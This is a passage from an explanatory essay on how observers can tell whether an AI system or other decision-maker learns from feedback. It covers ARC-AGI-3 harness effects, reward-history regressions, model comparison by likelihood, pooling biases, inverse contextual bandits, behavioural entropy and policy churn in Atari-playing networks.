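OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history got too long. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and a summary of its history. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

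A low score can come from the harness even if the model is able to learn. And when more memory raises the score, the gain may not all come from learning, because a player also needs memory to carry out a ten-move plan, even one based on rules it already knew. A tester could separate these two uses of memory by erasing it only between levels. If the model then needs many more actions on level 5 than it did with its memory intact, it had been using what it learned on levels 1 to 4.

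Solving a level doesn't prove that the system understood it. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays using AI tools and checked the findings by hand. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The first level happened to allow that mistake. The second required pushing shapes into place, and the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. It had formed a theory from what it saw and acted on it, so its policy wasn't fixed, but the theory was wrong. An observer who counted only completed levels would have concluded that the model learned on level 1 but not on level 2.

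High scores on private games are strong evidence that current models adapt within a game, because a model that ignored what happened on the screen could hardly finish in so few actions. It is less clear how much they learn from scratch. The foundation warns that a developer could train a model on many similar games, so that it only has to recognise which familiar mechanism it is facing. The paper reports something like this for the earlier ARC tests, where Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours although its prompt hadn't mentioned it. A reversal would also be informative, because if a key changed its function between two levels, the number of extra actions would measure how quickly the model gives up a rule that used to work.

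Weight updates aren't necessary for a high score. In the foundation's 2026 competition, systems had to run offline on limited hardware, and the winning team scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents tried short series of actions and wrote confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts into files. The system learned no weights from the test games. One submission loaded different weights after six hours, but Frieder had trained them beforehand. If its scores had jumped at that point, a plot of them over time could easily have been mistaken for evidence of sudden learning.

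### Testing whether past rewards predict the next choice

An observer who has only a record and can't change anything may still be able to tell whether the system uses feedback, if the record includes every choice and its result. The basic test is whether past rewards help predict the next choice once the present situation is known.

The second part of that condition matters. For example, a taxi driver might always work at the airport when it rains and in town when it doesn't. Airport days go well 80% of the time and town days 40%. It rains on half of all days, and each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. The driver then goes to the airport after 60% of good days but only 35% of bad ones. The driver responds only to the weather, but the pattern looks like learning from reward because good days tend to be rainy and rain tends to continue. If we look only at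 rainy days, the driver always goes to the airport, whatever happened the day before.

For the two levers, an observer can put all of this into one equation. Treat each result as a vote, as the tally player does, with $+1$ for the left lever and $-1$ for the right. Then fit

$$\log \frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = b_0 + b_1 x_t + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( c_j\, a_{t-j} + w_j\, v_{t-j} \right)$$

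Here $x_t$ describes the present situation, $a_{t-j}$ is the choice made $j$ trials ago ($+1$ for left and $-1$ for right) and $v_{t-j}$ is the vote from that trial. For a memoryless policy, every $c$ and every $w$ is zero. For repeat-or-switch, which always follows the latest vote, only $w_1$ is nonzero. The tally player gives every vote the same weight. A player that sticks to its last lever out of habit has a positive $c_1$ and puts no weight on the votes, so the equation includes past choices as well as past rewards.

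A weight of zero can also mean that the learning is over, as with a tally player that already has a long lead. If the record includes the early trials, the observer should therefore look at them separately.

### Fitting fixed and learning models to the record

Another approach is to write down several possible rules and calculate how probable each one makes the observed choices. Suppose a player chose the left lever on 14 of 20 trials. The best-fitting memoryless policy chooses left 70% of the time, and the probability that it produces exactly this record is

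$$0.7^{14} \times 0.3^{6} \approx 0.000005$$

Suppose also that repeat-or-switch correctly predicts 17 of the 19 choices after the first. If we allow the rule to make mistakes at that rate, the probability is

$$0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{17}{19}\right)^{17} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{19}\right)^{2} \approx 0.0008$$

The record is about 170 times as probable under repeat-or-switch as under the first model. Each model has one adjustable number, so neither has an advantage from being more flexible. But the comparison covers only these two models, and a third rule might fit the record better than both.

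It is usually easier to show that a player uses feedback than to identify how. A common learning model keeps a running value $V$, which starts at zero, and moves it towards each new vote:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(v_t - V_t), \qquad P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta V_t}}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the value, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the player acts on it. After one result favouring the left lever, a slow learner that acts consistently ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$) and a fast learner that acts less consistently ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$) both choose left with a probability of 73%. After three such results in a row, the probabilities are 94% and 85%, a difference that is hard to detect in a short record.

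In 2001 the economist Timothy Salmon tested how well such methods work for experimental games. Salmon simulated players that followed known learning rules, fitted the usual models to their choices, and found that the methods often had trouble identifying the rule behind the data. Anyone who fits models to a record of choices can run the same check. If a method can't recover the right rule from simulated players with equally long records, its results for the real players are little evidence of which rule they followed.

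Differences between players cause another problem when their data are pooled. Suppose half the players choose left on 90% of trials and the other half on 10%, and none of them reacts to anything. In the pooled data, players choose left after 82% of left choices but after only 18% of right ones. The last choice appears to influence the next one, but it only indicates which kind of player is probably choosing. The last reward appears to matter too. If the left lever pays off 80% of the time and the right lever 20%, players choose left after 69% of wins and 31% of losses.

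Nathaniel Wilcox showed in 2006 that pooling data from players who differ can distort comparisons between theories of learning. Economists often compare reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has paid off for them, with belief learning, in which they predict what their opponents will do. A player's past choices and payoffs carry information about how that player differs from others. Reinforcement models use more of this information, so they can fit pooled data better even if the players are really forming beliefs. Fitting each player separately avoids this bias but requires long records. Wilcox found that letting the parameters vary between players also greatly reduced the bias, even when the assumed form of that variation was wrong.

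### Changes in human decisions

Researchers often can't run experiments in medicine, and the records may not include the rewards. For example, a transplant team decides which patient gets a liver, but nobody writes down how satisfied the team was with the outcome. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) developed a method for inferring how decision-makers' priorities changed, using only the situations they faced and the choices they made.

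The method assumes that each option has measurable features and that the decision-maker gives each feature a weight. Suppose one patient scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.3 for expected benefit, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. If urgency has a weight of 2 and benefit a weight of 1, the totals are 2.1 and 1.6, so the first patient is more likely to get the organ. If the weights are swapped, the totals are 1.5 and 2.0, so the second patient is more likely to get it. An observer who sees enough decisions can estimate the weights at different times. These estimates allow for the situation at each time, because a change in the mix of patients doesn't by itself change the weights.

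Hüyük and colleagues offer two versions. One assumes that the decision-makers start with beliefs about the weights and revise them by Bayes' rule after each result. Since the results aren't in the record, the algorithm has to infer them along with the beliefs. The other version assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly over time.

The first version assumes learning, so it can't be evidence that learning took place. The second can show that priorities changed, but the cause might be a new guideline or new staff. Knowing that priorities changed may be all a policymaker needs. In one of the paper's illustrations, clinicians receive a guideline to rely on two features instead of a third, and the estimated weights show that only one of the two became more important.

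### Changing choices and a level score

Observers sometimes look for learning in how predictable a system's choices are. A beginner tries everything and an expert has a routine, so choices should become less random. Smaldino (2018), in *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?*, tested this idea with a simulated robot that learned to move around a rectangular arena. The measure of randomness was the entropy

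$$H = -\sum_{x} p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the robot takes action $x$. Two actions used equally often give 1 bit, and a single action used every time gives 0.

The robot went through eight policies in a typical run. The entropy of its actions fell at first, as expected, but rose between the sixth and seventh policies, and the robot's total reward fell. It had learned to turn left in a situation where it used to turn round. The left turn earned two points immediately instead of one, but it broke up the long straight runs that had earned the most. So the robot was still learning from its rewards when its choices became more random and its total reward fell.

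In larger networks, choices can keep changing without any visible effect on the score. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* measures how far a policy moves in a given state as

$$W = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{a} \left| \pi(a) - \pi'(a) \right|$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the policies before and after an update. A shift from 70% left to 60% left gives 0.1. If the network always picks the action it rates highest, $W$ is 1 when its pick changes and 0 when it doesn't, so the average over many states is the share of picks that changed.

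In networks learning to play Atari video games, a single update typically changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, after the score had levelled off, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. This happened even in Pong, where the network arguably already played perfectly.

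Most of these changes in the network's preferred actions can't have been steps towards a better policy. Over ten million updates, the preferred action in each state changes about a million times on average, and the games have at most 18 actions, so the network must keep returning to actions it had dropped. The changes weren't mainly swaps between equivalent actions either. A difference in choices between two checkpoints is good evidence that the policy isn't fixed, but an observer can infer very little from it about whether the system is improving.

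In many games, the constant churn in the networks' preferences let them learn well without the random actions that training software normally adds. When the researchers removed the random actions and also had the network choose actions using an older copy of itself, which they updated only occasionally, performance collapsed in most games.
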